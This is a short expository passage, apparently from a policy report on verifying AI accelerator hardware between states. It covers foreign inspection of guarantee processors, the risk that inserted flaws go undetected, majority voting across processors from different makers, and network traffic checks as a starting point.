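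Letting a foreign government examine the hardware answers the objection about hidden functions better than any manufacturer's assurance could. Such an examination would be most practical for a small guarantee processor built on an open-source root of trust. NVIDIA is unlikely to allow one for a whole GPU, and the US government might forbid it.

Joint inspection has its own risk, because every state that helps design the hardware gets a chance to weaken it. Petrie and Aarne fear subtle flaws that only whoever inserted them would know how to exploit, and say these may be very hard to rule out. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of methods for checking chips during design and manufacture, which found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

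One precaution would be to fit each device with three guarantee processors from different manufacturers. They would run the same instructions and act on the majority answer, so a flaw in one would not change the result. Petrie and Aarne caution that extra processors could also make sabotage easier, since each is another component someone could compromise.

States that cannot agree on a common chip might start with the traffic check, because each side could use its own equipment. They would learn less about the software on the accelerators, but neither would have to run a program that the other had signed.
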